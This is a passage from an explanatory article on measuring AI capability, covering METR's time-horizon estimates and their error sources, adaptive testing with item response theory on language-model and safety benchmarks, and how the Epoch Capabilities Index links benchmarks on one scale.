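METR treats each task's human time as exact, though it usually comes from a few attempts and sometimes from none. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the January suite, or about 66, use an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. The table above implies that 26 of these are among the 31 longest tasks, so about a fifth of the shorter tasks lack a measured time, compared with 84% of those 31.

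*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

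An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so it doesn't change the doubling time. Only an error whose factor varies with task length can change the doubling time.

Such an error could arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If each real doubling in difficulty therefore appeared as only 0.9 of a doubling in measured time, horizons would really be doubling every 118 days instead of every 131. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data. Experts who overestimate or underestimate how long the longest tasks take would have a similar effect, and this is a bigger risk in the November suite, where most task times are estimates.

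Leaving out failed attempts also biases the time estimates downward. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after eight, METR's method gives two hours. Counting the fourth attempt as eight hours gives 2.8. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR expects an error in the opposite direction. Its testers know less about a task than a professional who does similar work every day, so their times are probably longer than such a person would need. The first bias concerns how long METR's testers really take, and the second concerns whether they are the right people for the comparison.

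### Horizons at 80% and 99% success

Few employers would accept an assistant that fails half its tasks, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Under the logistic curve, the invented system with a 50% horizon of four hours would have a 99% horizon of about 25 seconds. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time reliably.

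Measuring a 99% time horizon would take many tasks. Even if a system solves every task of a given length, it takes about 300 tasks to show at 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 99%. A few broken tasks would also spoil the measurement. If faulty marking rejected correct solutions on 1% of the tasks, even a perfect system would score only about 99%. METR argues that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher reliability. That argument concerns how fast the horizon grows and doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is.

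The argument over reliability sharpened in November, when OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real work. According to Faisal's summary, they were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models give roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. METR didn't measure these longer horizons directly. Naam derived them from the models' scores on a general capability index from Epoch AI.

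METR has long warned against reading its horizons as a measure of everyday work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

Naam's essay discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such tasks. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks that employees assign, the invented system's 80% horizon would drop from 35 minutes to about 5. With 18% impossible, it would be about 24 times too short, compared with a gap of 33 times at OpenAI, and with 20% or more there would be no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would be a safer basis for comparison because it would shrink by only a little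 under half if 18% of tasks were impossible.

However, impossible tasks can't easily explain why the gap has grown. If their share is constant, the ratio between the two horizons should be too, but by Naam's figures it has roughly tripled since June. Either models are improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark tasks, or the extrapolation from METR's chart has been rising too fast.

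## Adaptive tests and scales that join several benchmarks

METR, like nearly all evaluators, gives every system the same tasks. Much of the test then consists of items that a strong system is almost certain to solve, which reveal little about its ability. Running every item is also expensive. According to Zhuang and colleagues, running one language model through all of HELM takes more than 4,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 in fees.

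A *computerised adaptive test* picks items to suit each test-taker. Zhuang and colleagues list the GRE, TOEFL and Duolingo among the human exams that use this method.

### Five steps of an adaptive test

The test needs an *item bank*, a stock of items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known from other systems' answers. It then works like this:

1. Start with a guess at the system's ability, usually the average.
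2. Give the unused item that provides the most information at the current estimate. In Rasch's model, that is the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
3. Mark the answer and re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit or the budget runs out.

Suppose the bank is the 40-item spread benchmark from earlier, with difficulties from −3.9 to 3.9 in steps of 0.2. The estimate starts at 0, and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 keeps it finite.

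| Step | Difficulty of the item | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Solved | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.1 | Solved | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | Solved | 2.51 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.5 | Failed | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.1 | Solved | 2.43 | 0.90 |

If the estimate stays near 2.4, the adaptive test reaches a standard error of 0.50 after about 20 items. Twenty items picked at random from the bank would give about 0.66, and all 40 would give 0.48. The 20 items that the adaptive test skips are so easy for this system that they add almost no information.

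An adaptive test makes a large bank practical by giving each system only some of its items. It doesn't widen the bank's signal bandwidth, because no selection from a bank can be more precise than the whole bank. Suppose a bank has 1,000 Rasch items spread evenly from −6 to 6, and each system can take only 50. An adaptive test gives a standard error of a little under 0.3 for any ability between −5 and 5. A fixed peaked test of 50 items matches that at its centre, but three logits away its standard error rises to 0.67. A fixed test of 50 evenly spread items has a standard error of about 0.49 over most of the range. Adaptive testing therefore avoids the trade-off between peaked and uniform tests that McBride described in 1979.

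Adaptive tests make it harder to compare two systems. If the systems took different items, we can't subtract their results item by item, and the comparison depends on accurate difficulty estimates for the items in the bank. Systems of similar ability will mostly get the same items, so the problem is worse for systems that are far apart, where we need less precision.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried the method on language models. They built item banks from six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, by fitting the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models. They then tested 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each of six other models. Adaptive tests are well suited to tracking training because a model's ability rises from almost nothing to a level where it solves most of the items.

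They compared adaptive selection with random samples of the same benchmarks, scored by plain accuracy, on three measures:

- *Validity* is how far a model's rank on one benchmark lies from its rank on another that is meant to test the same skill, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge. Lower is better.
- *Variance* is the sum of all the ups and downs between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the overall change during training. A score that rose steadily would get about 1.
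- *Saturation* is measured by the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. It is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher.

| | 10 random items | 10 adaptive items | 50 adaptive items | 500 random items | 500 adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (rank distance) | 20.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Variance | 29.0 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| Saturation (rank correlation) | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

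According to the paper's abstract, the method achieves higher validity and less variance on MMLU with fifty times fewer items. This holds for MMLU, but averaged over all six benchmarks, 10 adaptive items do slightly worse than 500 random ones on all three measures. Fifty adaptive items do better on all three, so a tenfold reduction in items is a fairer summary.

Hofmann and colleagues also scored random samples with IRT to separate the effect of the scoring from that of adaptive selection. Most of the gain in validity came from the IRT scoring. With 500 items, it cut the rank distance from 9.1 to 8.4, and adding adaptive selection cut it only to 8.3. The drop in variance came from adaptive selection. Random items scored with IRT had a variance of 10.9, slightly worse than plain accuracy, while adaptive items had 4.9.

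Two earlier methods, tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025), use IRT to pick a small fixed set of items that every model takes, about 100 per benchmark for tinyBenchmarks and 143 on average for metabench. In Hofmann and colleagues' comparison, metabench was about as valid as an adaptive test of the same length, and tinyBenchmarks was somewhat less valid. But tinyBenchmarks scores varied more between checkpoints than scores from 100 random items (30.5 against 19.8). An earlier paper attributed such results to IRT itself. The adaptive results suggest that the fixed set was the cause, since the same 100 items can't be informative at both ends of a training run.

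Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items. A random sample of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the information formula gives them little chance of being picked.

On HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. One model needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed-length test would have used more items than necessary at the start or been too imprecise midway through.

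All of this concerns base models during training, with abilities within the range of the 102 calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would reach these items within a few steps, and the test couldn't rank them by difficulty. An adaptive test therefore makes better use of its item bank's range, but it can't measure ability beyond the hardest sound item.

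If every calibration model fails an item with a wrong answer key, the item looks just like a very hard one. The protection against faulty items is therefore weakest among the items rated hardest, which the adaptive test gives to the strongest systems.

### Ten items from a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adaptive selection on the eight safety benchmarks to which they had fitted the two-parameter model. Each of the 192 AI models gave one answer per item. "Ability" here means a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests or answering truthfully.

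An adaptive test favours items with a high fitted discrimination. When the bank has been calibrated on few systems, some of those values are high by luck. To measure this effect, the researchers split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 most discriminating items from the first. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. Adding the priors described earlier raised this to 68%. On HarmBench, a similar test, the priors raised it from 38% to 76%. Without the priors, an adaptive test would choose items partly on noise, and its reported standard error would be too small.

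Using these priors, they calibrated the banks on three quarters of the models and tested the rest. About ten adaptive items were enough to produce rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. The benchmarks were HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful.

The paper reports that ten adaptive items save 97–99% compared with running the full benchmarks, but ten random items would save just as much. The adaptive items had 18–34% lower error than ten random ones, though 15 to 23 random items would match them if error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. By 50 items, random samples predicted the full score at least as well as adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks. This is probably because the full score averages everything in the benchmark, and a random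 sample represents that mixture better than a set of the most discriminating items does.

The designers of an adaptive test must also specify which ability it estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. OR-Bench-Hard was at the opposite end of the first factor from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with correlations of about −0.7, because a model that refuses everything does well on those two and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. A single "safety ability" for all eight benchmarks would average out this conflict. The researchers concede that they can't clearly tell from the data whether there are two factors or three.

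### Putting two benchmarks on one scale

An adaptive test's item bank limits its range, so widening that range means adding harder items, often from another benchmark. Separately fitted benchmarks don't share a scale, but psychometricians connect such scales through shared items or shared test-takers.

Two tests can be joined through shared questions, called *anchor items*. If those questions have an average difficulty of 0.4 on one Rasch scale and −0.8 on the other, adding 1.2 to every value on the second scale aligns the two. This fails if newer systems have seen the anchor items in training. Those systems then look more capable than they are, and the new items they took look harder than they are.

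AI benchmarks rarely share items, so most links between them rely on systems that were tested on both. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of contest-style maths problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If we treat each benchmark as a set of Rasch items of equal difficulty, the model's ability is 1.27 logits above the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME and 1.45 below that of FrontierMath. FrontierMath is therefore about 2.7 logits harder, and we can use this difference to compare a system tested only on one benchmark with a system tested only on the other.

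Errors in either benchmark's score also affect the link between them. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath had a 43% error rate in Tiers 1–3, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make the highest possible score 100%. This raises the model's score from 19% to 33% and shrinks the gap between the benchmarks from 2.7 logits to 2.0.

A link needs at least one system that scores between the floor and the ceiling on both benchmarks. Here is an invented case without one, in which each benchmark has 100 Rasch items of equal difficulty:

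| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 30% |
| D | 100% | 70% |

A and B are 1.7 logits apart, and so are C and D, but the scores give only a lower limit on the gap between the two pairs. B scored zero on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is at least 3.5 logits above B and at least 4.3 above the easy benchmark. C's perfect score on the easy benchmark gives the same lower limit for the gap between the benchmarks. C is therefore at least 2.6 logits ahead of B, but the table would look the same whether the true gap were 3 logits or 30.

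If another system, E, scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one, the gap between the benchmarks is 5.9 logits, and C is 4.2 logits ahead of B. The link's standard error is large, about 0.65 logits, because E's scores are close to the ceiling and the floor. Five such systems would reduce it to about 0.3. Errors also add up if connecting the easiest benchmark to the hardest takes a chain of links.

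Software usually returns an answer even without a system like E. A common fix for scores of 100% is to clip them to something slightly lower. If we clip C's perfect score to 99.9%, C comes out 6.9 logits above the easy benchmark. If we clip it to 99%, C comes out 4.6 logits above, and the 2.3-logit difference comes entirely from the clipping value we chose.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) joins 59 benchmarks by using models tested on more than one of them, based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index covers 264 models. Its benchmarks range from old ones such as HellaSwag and GSM8K to FrontierMath Tier 4, and include ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and METR's time horizons.

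The formula is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI fits all three together from published scores, without item-level results. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

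A benchmark's slope describes how wide a range of models it can separate. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI-1 and about 35 on WeirdML. WeirdML therefore covers nearly three times the range, but each index point changes its score less.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, uses the index to convert benchmark scores into index values with error bars. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to an index of 161.6 ± 0.75. A score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4, because the curve relating score to index is about five times flatter there. These error bars assume that scores are equally noisy everywhere, which the post warns is wrong near 0% and 100%. In Epoch AI's current model, noise shrinks towards those ends, which would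 reduce the error bar at 95% to about 1.7, still more than twice the error bar at 50%.

To keep the links between benchmarks sound, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that score only near the floor or ceiling. It keeps the extreme scores of the models that qualify, but clips them to between 0.1% and 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on how the scores are clipped.

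As of November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, 174, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian statistical model, which produces a range of plausible scores for each AI model instead of a single best fit. The switch moved scores for AI models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The new version also estimates the probability that one AI model is more capable than another, which was 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1.

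Bogaart and colleagues add that Fable 5.2 is above the trend for reasoning models. That claim requires more than a correct ranking, because it compares the sizes of steps at different points on the scale. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this follows from the convention of measuring in log-odds, and Epoch AI notes that other things we care about need not be linear in index points. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, offers better-justified uncertainty estimates, but these can't establish how much capability a point represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down lack a proper scale. This objection doesn't undermine rankings, but it weakens claims about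 acceleration, which are more convincing if they hold on several differently built scales.

### What one number hides

The index assumes that a single capability explains scores on every benchmark. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke an earlier version of the index down by subject:

| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
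| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not listed | 167 |

Astra is ahead overall, but someone choosing a model to write software would do better with Fable 5.1. The overall lead also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. Even if neither model changed, adding mathematics benchmarks would probably widen Astra's lead, and adding programming benchmarks could reverse it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very capable in its field.

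Uneven strengths can also distort the links between benchmarks. Suppose the only system that took both a language benchmark and a hard mathematics benchmark is one logit better at mathematics than at everything else. The fit attributes its good mathematics result to easy problems and sets that benchmark's difficulty one logit too low, so every system that took only the mathematics benchmark gets an ability estimate one logit too low. Adding more shared systems helps only if their strengths differ, and ten models from one developer might all be strong in the same subjects.

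*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, adds human results to the data, which makes the problem worse. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty suits both. The post therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This describes uneven systems better, but each axis then needs its own systems that score between floor and ceiling on several benchmarks of that kind, to link them. Epoch AI has run into a shortage of such scores in its subject indexes, which leave out any model with fewer than two scores between 5% and 95% in the subject.
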